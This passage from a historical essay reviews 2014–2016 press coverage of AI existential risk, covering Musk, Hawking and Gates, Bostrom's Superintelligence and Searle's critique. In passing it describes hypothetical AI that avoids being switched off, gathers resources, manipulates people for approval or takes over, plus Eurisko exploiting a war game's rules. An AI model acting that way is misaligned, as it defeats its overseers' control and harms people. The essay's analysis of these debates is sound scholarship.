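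LessWrong readers were most interested in Russell. One was startled to see him among the authors and thought his name mattered because AI was his field, but gave little weight to the physicists, who were well outside theirs. The member who posted the link found nothing new in the article but still called it the biggest endorsement the cause had received. That member was sorry that Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, had not signed, and would have preferred a more respectable publication. Another reader also doubted the venue, because the *Huffington Post* ran celebrity secrets alongside the article.

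One reader complained that the article contained very little argument and would not have persuaded anyone who wasn't already worried. Another replied that it was an argument from authority, and that nobody could reasonably expect more from six paragraphs for people so unfamiliar with the subject. That is a fair defence, but it also means that readers had to take the most important part on trust, so they had good reason to ask who the authorities were.

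### Musk, Hawking and Gates in about 270 words

The statements that made the most news over the following months were much shorter than the article. On 3 August 2014, Musk posted two tweets totalling 34 words. Pasick (2014) reprinted both in full in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In the first, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wrote "We need to be super careful with AI", which he called "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the second, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", a possibility he called "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one.

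Pasick's headline mentioned robots, although Musk had not. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* said Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising", which fits the *Terminator* films much better than the book. The Christian Science Monitor noted that users had shared or liked the tweet thousands of times, so reporters were also covering something already popular.

On 24 October Musk spoke for more than an hour at an MIT aerospace symposium, where most of the audience's questions were about space travel, according to a summary relayed in *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014). One person asked about AI, and the Daily Dot printed Musk's whole answer, about 100 words. "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is," Musk said, "it's probably that." He said he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international regulation. He then said,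 "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and recalled stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon.

Reporters liked Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon, but they mostly failed to convey that he was guessing. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had said "guess" and "probably" in the same sentence. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) printed the full sentence but put only "Biggest Existential Threat" in the headline. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* added two comparisons that are not in his answer. The demon was also an unlucky choice of image, because two years earlier Sandberg had used research into summoning demons as his example of something sensible people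 would refuse to fund.

Hawking's remark also came up while he was discussing something else. In an interview published on 2 December, the BBC asked him about his new speech software, which learns how he thinks and suggests his next word. He answered that developing full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC based its headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, on that sentence. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP, quotes him more fully and begins the sentence with "But I think". The whole passage is 64 words long, and its only argument is that a machine could redesign itself faster and faster while biological evolution kept people slow.

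On 28 January 2015 Gates took questions from Reddit users. One asked how great a threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic would protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* reproduced his 70-word reply, which did not address encryption. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", he wrote. He expected machines to do many jobs first, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and to become a concern a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) described this as a concern about "super robots with the potential to threaten mankind".

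These four statements total about 270 words, roughly half the length of the April article. None contains the word "robot", and none explains why a machine would have harmful goals. Gates at least knew of that part of the argument. *Bill Gates*, a LessWrong thread, discusses an earlier occasion when he addressed the problem of strong AI with conflicting goals. One member noticed that Gates did not want research to slow down. Another joked that the paperclip machine was the second coming of Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to interrupt Microsoft Office users.

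### Witnesses who quoted each other

Each new statement made the next one easier to report. The BBC quoted Musk to show that Hawking was not alone, and Gates then cited Musk. Quartz put Hawking in its headline too, though Gates had not named him. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reported that when Reddit users asked Gates again in March 2016, he said he agreed with both men. A columnist in the Otago Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper, introduced Musk as "Expert A" and Hawking as "Expert B".

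Newspaper readers probably thought that several brilliant people had reached the same conclusion separately. The technology writer David Pogue centered his October 2015 Scientific American column, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, on that impression. It was one thing for an easily frightened public to mistrust AI, he wrote: "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" Pogue then undermined this point by saying that all three were responding to an initiative of Tegmark's.

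Pogue was only partly right about Tegmark. Tegmark had written the April article with Hawking, and both Hawking and Musk were his advisers at FLI. But Musk's tweet came from reading Bostrom, Hawking was answering the BBC, and Gates was answering a stranger on Reddit. The three men weren't speaking for Tegmark, but they had taken up an existing argument rather than reaching their views independently. Their agreement shows that the argument could persuade clever people from other fields, which is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would have been.

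### Galanos on "expanding experts"

The best-known study of these statements is *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), by Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology. Galanos calls the speakers prestigious commentators, meaning people who are famous for achievement in another field and whose statements on AI the press treats as authoritative.

The study uses a theory of expertise from the Cardiff sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who think people become experts by spending time with experts. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) concentrates on interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently after long contact with the people who work in it. Contributory expertise, by contrast, is the ability to do the work. A reporter who has covered physics for twenty years may be able to follow an argument between physicists without being able to run an experiment.

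Collins and Evans mostly considered the gap between specialists and the public. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, adds the "expanding expert", a leading figure who uses the prestige of one field to become a spokesperson in another.

As evidence, Galanos compiled a chronology of public statements from 2014 to 2018 and looked for traces of them in British, American and European Union policy documents. Galanos concluded that the commentators were undeniably experts in their own fields, but that their knowledge of AI "remains questionable" and AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos wanted policymakers to include AI experts.

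The description of an expanding expert fits Hawking and Gates very well, but not Russell, who was one of the April article's four authors and had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. The thesis lists Hawking, Musk, Gates and Tegmark as the influential figures who issued warnings, which includes two of the article's authors but leaves out the one who taught AI. The Independent had done much the same in its headline. Russell's involvement doesn't make the physicists experts, but he had undoubted contributory expertise and was willing to sign everything they signed.

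AI researchers also appeared in the press. Ingham and Mollard's AFP report on Hawking includes comments from seven other people, at least four of them specialists in AI or computing. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no data to support it. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime. But these specialists were answering a question that a physicist had raised, so Galanos has a stronger case about who chose the subject than about who got to speak.

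The thesis also uses the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough. People who produce knowledge about a technology know its weak points, so they tend to be less certain about it than enthusiasts slightly further from the work. This predicts that outsiders will be overconfident, and Musk's remark about the demon clearly fits. But Musk also described his view as a guess, Hawking spoke of what "could" happen, and Gates put the problem decades ahead. Much of the certainty came from headline writers, who were even further from the work.

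A more basic difficulty is deciding whose field AI risk is. Galanos complains in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, the summary of a later talk, that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge". Programming experience should help someone judge how near AGI is. It helps less with Omohundro's argument about a chess robot, because that argument depends on what follows from having a goal, and nobody in 2014 had programmed a machine smarter than people.

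If long contact with a subject makes someone an expert, Bostrom and the forum regulars had a better claim to expertise than almost anyone. Musk had a weaker one. He had read Bostrom's book and invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build human-level AI, and the thesis quotes him saying he invested to "keep an eye on" the field. A sceptic could object that astrologers also spend years in each other's company, and the objection is sound. The theory can help identify who belongs to a field, but not whether the field's conclusions are true.

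The objection to outsiders has also weakened over time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, name Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, as leading advocates of strong safeguards. Neither man is an outsider to AI. Their later views don't make Hawking an expert in 2014, but they show that well-qualified people can come to share a poorly qualified speaker's warning.

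### Credit for the originators

The people who had developed the argument received uneven credit. The April article listed MIRI, CSER, FHI and FLI among the few places doing serious research on the problem. It credited Good with the idea of self-improving machines and Vernor Vinge with the word "singularity", but it did not name Bostrom, Omohundro or Yudkowsky. A LessWrong reader was surprised that Russell then left MIRI out of an interview, since his textbook mentions both Friendly AI and Yudkowsky. Another reader answered that MIRI had no standing in mainstream academia and would not gain any soon.

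The press gave Bostrom much more credit in August, because Musk had named him. Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) explained who Bostrom was and described FHI and CSER. CSER posted a notice about the article, *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), which added that *Tech Times* had also cited the two institutes. But the BBC's December report on Hawking quoted Musk on the long-term danger without mentioning Bostrom or any of the institutes.

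These few articles suggest that reporters credited whoever was easiest to look up. Bostrom had an Oxford post and a new book with a short title, while Yudkowsky had hundreds of blog posts. Prejudice against amateurs may also have played a part, but a reporter with only an hour for research had practical reasons to stop at Bostrom.

Hawking's fame could help less famous people who shared his view get it reported. After he spoke out, AFP quoted Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, who said she was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had done so, because "I've been saying the same thing for years".

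MIRI also got a hearing outside the forums. In Washington, Nate Soares, by then its executive director, joined an Information Technology and Innovation Foundation discussion of whether AI was a threat. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that the panel balked at the idea of a sudden *Terminator*-like world. Soares, who wasn't arguing for that scenario, told the audience that the call to action was not to stop doing AI. He complained that each year people spent thousands of working years and billions of dollars making AI more capable, and very little making it safe.

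Famous names sometimes got the missing half of the argument into print. Pogue's column opened with Gates, Hawking and Musk, but it went on to Tegmark's example of a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, which delivers a passenger covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Despite its headline, Scientific American's companion piece, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, gave a clear account of a badly chosen goal. In it, Tegmark compared obedient machines to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat.

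### Whether fame cost the argument credibility

Some researchers disliked hearing about AI from celebrities. Ganascia's complaint about evidence is one example, and Mathieu Lafourcade, an AI language specialist at Montpellier, called Hawking's warning "a little apocalyptic". Even FLI, which had Hawking and Musk as advisers, became uneasy. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, published on FLI's website, Krakovna (2015) observed that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and directed readers to Scott Alexander's list of concerned AI researchers.

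This does not show that fame made researchers more sceptical. The argument already had little credibility among them, since the panel of AI researchers that met at Asilomar in 2009, five years before Musk's tweets, was doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Nobody is known to have asked the same researchers their opinion before and after the celebrity statements. Ganascia and Lafourcade might have rejected the idea just as firmly if they had read it on LessWrong, though they might never have seen it there.

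Fame changed what people argued about. When a newspaper offers Hawking's reputation as the reason to worry, critics can reply that other experts disagree, and both sides can compare lists of names without discussing the argument itself. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey of researchers' opinions. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Etzioni had not addressed the reasoning that made Bostrom's book influential.

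The philosopher Don Howard, writing after another of Musk's warnings in 2017, complained that the argument for catastrophe "is rarely spelled out in detail", and the remarks of Musk, Hawking and Gates did little to spell it out. Howard therefore supplied a version himself in *Apocalyptomania*. He traced the idea to Ray Kurzweil, who expected superintelligence to go well. In Howard's version, the machines would decide to keep people as pets, treat them as expendable or exterminate them as a threat.

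## How reviews and long magazine articles summarised the argument

Book reviews and magazine features were long enough to include the explanation that Musk, Hawking and Gates left out of their warnings. From July 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave editors a reason to publish these pieces.

### *Superintelligence* and its reviewers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom first describes how somebody might build a superintelligence. He then argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and spends the rest of the book on ways to avoid it. The publisher's summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book uses the same comparison as Price's press release for CSER: the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.

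In the book, Bostrom also turns the forums' dispute about speed into a formula. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the academic journal *Futures*, described it as effort divided by difficulty. Intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving a machine, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. People supply most of the effort until a "crossover point", after which the machine does, so O rises along with I. If R stays constant and O is proportional to I, growth is exponential, as in Yudkowsky's example of the reinvested bond. If R rises quickly enough, growth slows down instead. Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise, but he thought people should take a faster one seriously.

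This material is demanding for a general reader, and Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, adding in a note that he didn't know which ones. The book still became a *New York Times* bestseller, which the *Financial Times* described as surprising in a July 2016 feature.

The first newspaper reviews were respectful. *The Economist* thought that much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but that the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thought even if it seemed remote. Clive Cookson, science editor of the *Financial Times*, complained of opaque philosophical language but was convinced by the case for starting work on machines' values. In *The Guardian*, Caspar Henderson noted that predictions of human-level AI had been failing since the 1960s, but advised readers not to dismiss the possibility. All three reviewers separated the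 question of when such machines might arrive from whether anyone should think about them now, which few reports of Musk's tweets had done.

Magazine reviews were also favourable. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* said readers of Bostrom's book would come away "unsettled, if not downright frightened", and warmly recommended the opening and closing chapters. Bostrom explains the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in the middle of the book, so somebody who read only the recommended chapters would probably have missed the reasons for alarm.

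Several writers approached the book through fiction. Issues in Science and Technology's *Machine Smart* started with the golems of the Talmud, and Reason's *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity* started with the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, mentioned an "evil robot overlord" but replaced it in the next sentence with a superintelligence that wants more paperclips. An opening like hers doesn't weaken the argument, because the correction follows immediately.

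*Slate* printed an extract from Bostrom's book, on how intelligence relates to goals, under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the community site MetaFilter, reproduced the headline. The orthogonality thesis does not include a probability of disaster, so it cannot justify the headline by itself, but *Slate*'s readers could at least check the headline against Bostrom's own words.

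### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle wrote the best-known hostile review, in *The New York Review of Books* of 9 October 2014. He reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together with a book by Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, and thought both men had overlooked consciousness.

*John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) explains the distinction that Searle's case starts from. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as money and marriage. Searle put a computer's calculations in the second group, since they are calculations only to the people who interpret them. When Floridi complained about Searle's review, Searle repeated the point in his reply in The New York Review of Books, saying that books and temperature gauges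 hold information only in a derivative sense because all information depends on conscious minds.

Searle supported this with his Chinese room argument of 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers may convince people outside that the person inside speaks Chinese, but that person doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

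Searle applied this to Bostrom by arguing that a computer running a program is not conscious, and that without consciousness it has no real beliefs, desires or motives. A machine would need a real motive to set out by itself to destroy people, so he concluded that such machines are "not a real danger". He allowed that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but the motive would then be the programmer's.

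Searle anticipated the obvious reply, conceding that nobody cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious. He thought malice was different, because "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real".

That sentence is the weak point of Searle's review, because Bostrom was not worried about malice. Hibbard (2014) replied that September in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, arguing that the danger lies in what a machine does, regardless of what it experiences. One of his examples was a machine that depends on people's approval and gets it by modifying the people.

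Bostrom had already addressed the objection in *Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes a note from the book in which he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", the philosophers' term for thoughts that are really about something. He names Searle and calls the question irrelevant to the book. Searle does not mention the note in his review.

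MIRI also cited a real case of harm without motive. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. Searle had argued that IBM's Deep Blue did not literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, since it was conscious of nothing. MIRI asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight steered by Deep Blue. They would want to know where the knight was going to move, whether or not the computer met a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

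In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Olle Häggström accepted the Chinese room argument for the sake of argument but still denied that it rules out an uprising. He pointed out that Searle had admitted that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. If Searle is right, the duplicate has no desires, but it has something that produces the same behaviour, which Häggström called "z-desires" (z for zombie). A person can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate can form a new z-desire to do so.

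He then applied the same point to ordinary chess programs. They tune themselves by playing many fast games against versions of themselves, and may come to rate positions with both rooks on the same file highly, although no programmer told them to. The program's z-desire to put its rooks there moves them just as well as a real desire would. A paperclip machine could develop a z-desire to remove people in the same way.

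Häggström's reply is the most damaging of these because it relies on Searle's own admission that an unconscious machine could duplicate everything people do. Such a machine could also plan as well as people can, so Searle could not argue that an unconscious machine would never plan well enough to be dangerous. Without the admission, he could have made that argument, and MIRI conceded that nobody understood consciousness well enough to rule it out.

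David Chalmers had already proposed a simple way round the question of whether a machine is truly intelligent, which was to measure its intelligence wholly by its behaviour. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. A reader quoted Chalmers's passage in a reply to *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Some readers found the review more persuasive. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, took it to mean that computers, like fires and nuclear reactions, endanger people only through misuse because they have no will. Fire is a poor example for Searle's side, because it has no will either and often causes damage that nobody intended. Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the Hedgehog Review article, thought Searle had argued persuasively but was not reassured. He was more worried that people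 already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires.

Searle also told his readers that Bostrom expected intelligent computers "soon". MIRI called this exactly backwards. Bostrom thought that the AI researchers in a recent survey were too confident of success this century, and that the chance of still having no human-level machine by 2075, or even 2100, was higher than 10 per cent. Readers of *The New York Review of Books* got a serious argument about consciousness from an eminent philosopher, but it was aimed at a machine that was malicious and would arrive soon, and Bostrom's book doesn't describe the machine as either.

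### Seven articles compared

Seven pieces published between 2014 and March 2016 give an idea of how much of the reasoning reached other readers. They are an opinion article, a list of objections, two pieces about reviews or reviewing, an insider's essay, a profile and a list of myths. They were chosen for variety and because, with one exception, anyone can read them in full. The exception is the Vox list, whose entry relies on a point-by-point summary in Electronic Design, *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). Because the group is small and hand-picked, it shows what kinds of summary existed but not how common each kind was.

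Muehlhauser wrote the insider's essay, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, for the World Economic Forum while he ran MIRI. Gizmodo published the list of myths, *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, in the week of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The profile is Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention*, which *The New Yorker* published in November 2015.

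The table records whether each piece explains that a clever machine could have almost any goal (orthogonality), that most goals give it reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off (convergence), and that human values are hard to specify.

| Piece | Orthogonality | Convergence | Human values | How it responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues, *Huffington Post* | No | No | No | Accepts the danger without giving these reasons |
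| Vox list, from Electronic Design | No | No | No | Argues that a machine could not take over |
| The Hedgehog Review | No | No | No | Discusses whether machine intelligence is real |
| World Economic Forum | By example | Yes | Yes | Defends them; allows that safety may prove easier than feared |
| Brundage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepts them; reports doubts about speed |
| Khatchadourian | Partly | Yes | Yes | Reports doubts about timing and self-improvement |
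| Gizmodo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reports two objections, with replies |

The two pieces that try to reassure readers, or report someone else's attempt to, explain none of the three premises. The four that explain the premises mostly raise no objection to them. Hardly anyone in the seven pieces states a premise and then argues against it.

Muehlhauser fitted the main points into a short essay, so length does not explain the difference. He borrowed two sentences from Stuart Russell, one on how hard human values are to pin down and the other on why a capable system would protect itself and acquire resources. He covered orthogonality by listing goals such a system might have, from making paperclips to winning an election. He admitted that these points alone do not prove a serious threat, because the problem might turn out like the damage to the ozone layer, which governments agreed to fix.

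Timothy B. Lee's list for Vox came out in August 2014, partly in reply to comments Bostrom had made on the same site. Lee gave five reasons not to worry:

1. Solving hard problems takes knowledge that nobody has written down, just as an English speaker locked up with books about Chinese would never become fluent.
2. Machines depend on people for energy, materials and repairs, and robots that did this work would need still more robots to service them.
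3. Nobody can simulate a brain accurately, because small errors in each neuron add up, as they do in weather forecasts.
4. Power comes from relationships more than from intelligence, which is why presidents are not chess prodigies.
5. Intelligence will lose value as it becomes common, while land, energy and minerals will stay scarce.

None of these is about a machine's goals. Most are about whether a machine could defeat everyone else, a separate claim that even MIRI considered uncertain. Lee's first point resembles Hanson's view that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, and a reader of *Hard Takeoff* had raised his second in 2008. Lee was therefore closer to what the forums actually disputed than his critics there acknowledged.

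His fourth reason is weaker. Lee saw no reason why a computer would be better than a human scientist at recruiting people to "an evil plot". But a superintelligence would also be better than people at persuasion. One can doubt that such a machine is possible, but it makes little sense to assume it exists and then give it a scientist's social skills. The word "evil" also gives readers the wrong idea of the machine's motive.

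Khatchadourian used a real program to explain how an AI could do harm without being hostile. In 1981 a program called Eurisko taught itself a naval war game over 10,000 matches and settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them meant to be destroyed. It won a national tournament, and its opponents insisted on changing the rules. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships, because the sailors on them did not count towards the result. Khatchadourian then asked readers to suppose that such a program were superintelligent and had an internet connection. It might gather resources and prevent anyone from turning it off, while caring about people no more than people care about ants.

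That passage is excellent but takes up very little of a very long article. The profile is rated only "partly" for orthogonality because Khatchadourian wrote that a machine need not share human emotions or social awareness, but did not add that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Most of the objections he collected from AI researchers were about how far away the machines were. Russell told him that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

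Gizmodo gave more space than the others to objections to the argument's premises. One, from Kant by way of Chalmers, was that if morality goes with intelligence, a superintelligent machine should be unusually moral too. Stuart Armstrong of FHI answered that there are many smart war criminals, which at least shows that intelligence does not guarantee good morals in people. The other objection came from Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, who thought the usual disaster scenario incoherent because it needs a machine that knows its plan results from a design error and carries it out regardless. He argued that a machine with such contradictions in its thinking would be too stupid to be dangerous. Armstrong's colleague Peter McIntyre answered that a superintelligence would know exactly what people had meant and might still be indifferent to it, much as people understand what mice want and set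 traps anyway. This answers Loosemore if the machine's goal is what the programmers wrote and not what they intended. The article did not discuss whether engineers would build a machine that way.

In its list of myths, Gizmodo wrongly reported that Hawking had warned that AI could be our "worst mistake in history". In the article he signed, the potential mistake was dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

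Paul Ford's 2015 essay on the fear of AI, for *MIT Technology Review*, presented both optimists and pessimists. Longreads (2015), a site that recommends long articles, reprinted a passage in which the pessimists are Hawking, who feared that people could not compete with advanced AI, and Musk, represented by his tweet and a $10 million grant to FLI. Choosing an excerpt also filters what readers see, and those who read only this one saw the same famous names again.

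### Alexander's parody and the *Futures* review

Scott Alexander made fun of the coverage in his August 2014 Slate Star Codex post, *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*. He wrote imaginary news items about familiar disasters, each with a fault he had noticed in articles about AI.

In one item, a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and also "cause thousands of people to be put out of work", which substitutes job losses for extinction. Another item, about an asteroid, turns into a report on landslides in which geologists recommend stronger cliffs, so a nearer, smaller problem and its remedy replace the original ones. Gizmodo later included the confusion of job losses with extinction in its list of myths, citing Martin Ford, who wrote a book about automation and thought people often conflated the two subjects.

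Other items concern tone. A story about terrorists seizing a state opens with thrillers and action films. A rigorous article about climate change has a picture from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, much as the BBC illustrated its CSER story with a Terminator. Two more items treat the danger as a hobby. In one, "meteorology nerds" turn their "giant brains" to a hurricane, and in the other, a plague that kills everyone it infects is fascinating for people who like microbiology.

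The sharpest item is about a possible Russian invasion of Ukraine. Tacticians suggest that the 5th Battalion might parachute in at night. Experts reply that this battalion cannot make night drops, and the newspaper concludes that Russia will not invade. Lee's third reason has the same fault. Bostrom discussed simulated brains as one of several routes and thought AI was the most plausible, so showing that simulation is impossible would not refute most of his case.

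A reader of the blog also objected to Lee's comparison with the weather, arguing that forecasting next month's weather requires extreme accuracy, but producing weather that looks real requires much less. Similarly, a simulated brain would only have to think roughly as well as a person, not predict what one particular person will do.

Alexander did not link his items to particular articles, and a parody can make a rare fault look common. He also acknowledged that the media had done "a much better job than I expected" and deserved some credit. The first commenter was even more forgiving, reasoning that most AI researchers study useful programs, not AGI, so reporters who ask them about danger will hear about ordinary dangers and print those.

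In January 2015, MIRI was surprised by how positive and thoughtful most of the coverage had been. It expected readers to remember "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" and this worried it more than the coverage itself did.

Brundage was harsher that summer, writing in his *Futures* review that misdescriptions of Bostrom and his supporters "abound in the media". His main examples were opinion articles that claimed to debunk Musk and Gates by listing things current AI could not do. Alexander had also parodied this reasoning, with scientists who tell the public not to worry about runaway warming because "Carbon dioxide levels are not that high yet". Brundage explained that Bostrom thought making superintelligent machines safe could take so long that research should start decades ahead.

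Alexander and MIRI's disagreement with Brundage is smaller than it looks, because they were judging the coverage as a whole against low expectations, while he was complaining mostly about rebuttals. He cited two rebuttals, from the technology site Gigaom and *Business Insider*, and did not count the rest, so "abound" is an informed impression. Rebuttals were especially likely to get the argument wrong, because a columnist answering a tweet by Musk has no explanation to work from and must guess what Musk was afraid of, while a reporter who summarises a book badly may still quote the author's explanation.

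Brundage's own review includes two better objections. He reported that Katja Grace, a researcher who led a reading group on the book at LessWrong, had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress, which casts doubt on how much O matters in Bostrom's formula. Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might stop any intelligence from advancing further, which means that R could rise steeply. Both objections concern points where the argument could fail. Brundage found Grace's on LessWrong and Bengio's in *Popular Science*, so the press did sometimes print objections of this kind.

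### When the community became the story

Some journalists were more interested in the people who made the argument. In July 2012 the *New York Observer* ran Nitasha Tiku's "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", about what its headline called New York's "Futurist Set". In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about Roko's basilisk in *Slate*, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In January 2015 *Harper's* published "Come With Us If You Want to Live", whose title adapts a line from *The Terminator*. It was Sam Frank's account of his time among Silicon Valley's "apocalyptic libertarians".

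The basilisk came from a 2010 LessWrong post by a member called Roko. He imagined a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, that would punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. The threat would give people a reason to help. It could apply only to those who had heard of it, so reading the post seemed to put the reader in danger, like meeting the eyes of the mythical basilisk.

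The reasoning has a serious gap. Once the machine exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped, so it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Roko's idea relied on unusual theories of decision-making, in which the machine's later choice can matter because people predicted it. Even under those theories, the machine has no reason to threaten someone who refuses to give in to such threats.

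Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. He regarded it as a possible information hazard, meaning an idea that could harm people who learn it. If he wanted people to forget the post, the ban was a mistake, because it attracted reporters who ignored most of LessWrong's other strange posts. Later accounts dismissed the reports of panicking readers as exaggerated.

The basilisk is not part of the AI risk argument, and it is nearly the opposite of Omohundro's chess robot. The robot is dangerous because its goal takes no account of people, whereas the basilisk would deliberately punish those who had not helped to create it. *Slate* readers who knew only Auerbach's article could easily have thought that LessWrong users feared a vengeful, godlike machine. The magazine did not describe a machine like Omohundro's until two months later, when it published an extract from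 Bostrom.

No known study has measured how these portraits affected readers' trust. By Sandberg's silliness heuristic, they would have done harm, because they made the subject seem to belong to an odd group. There are a few signs of this. A reader of Alexander's blog complained, under his parody, that scientists outside "the narrow world of Kurzweil fandom" did not take the idea seriously. Another thought researchers in related fields avoided the term AGI so that nobody would associate them with Kurzweil. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away for fear of being taken for cranks themselves. But these fears are older than the three articles, and Kurzweil had done much more than Roko to create them.

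Khatchadourian's profile described Bostrom as well as his argument. Bostrom drank his lunch as a vegetable smoothie, avoided handshakes, chewed nicotine gum and wore an ankle band with instructions for a company that would freeze him when he died. The profile also included the view of Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, who considered the whole debate religious, with an end-of-days story for people who could not face the human condition.

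One passage could have misled readers more than the smoothie. To explain why Bostrom cared about extinction, Khatchadourian described his calculation about a future with trillions of digital minds. If such a future has even a 1 per cent chance, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of 1 per cent is worth more than billions of present lives. The argument is about how much extinction matters, and it would apply equally to asteroids. Bostrom did not think the probability of danger from AI was tiny, and he told Khatchadourian that human-level AI might well arrive within the lifetime of people already alive. But a reader might take the calculation as his reason for fearing AI, and conclude that the fear depended on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number.

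Reporters still had good reasons to write about the community. By 2015 private money was paying for a new field of research. Musk gave FLI $10 million, of which $1.5 million went to a centre that Bostrom led, and Bostrom's institute was helping to judge the applications for the rest. Readers are entitled to know who pays for research and who decides where the money goes, as they are with a drug trial. The forum's members had asked such questions first. Karnofsky, for example, had examined the Singularity Institute's conduct as well as its ideas.

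The deleted post was also fair to report, since a site devoted to clear thinking had dealt with an uncomfortable idea by banning it. Auerbach ended his article by saying that he was less worried about the basilisk than about people who believed they had risen above conventional morality. That is a reasonable worry about people who hope to decide what values a superintelligence will have.

Personal details matter when they could affect someone's judgement. Bostrom's membership of a cryonics company is relevant because a person who hopes that future technology will revive him may find it too easy to believe in extremely powerful machines. But the same hope is a reason to want those machines soon, yet Bostrom was urging caution. Khatchadourian noticed the ankle band at the Royal Society in London, shortly before Bostrom told an audience of AI researchers that it would be "tragic" if machine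 intelligence never reached its full capacity. The smoothie has no bearing on his argument, though the detail probably kept some readers interested until the part about Eurisko.

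## How the press presented disagreement among AI researchers

Newspaper readers who had heard from Musk, Hawking and Gates still did not know whether the people who build AI agreed with them. A meeting held by the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 could have helped answer that question, but the institute did not invite reporters.

### The Puerto Rico conference

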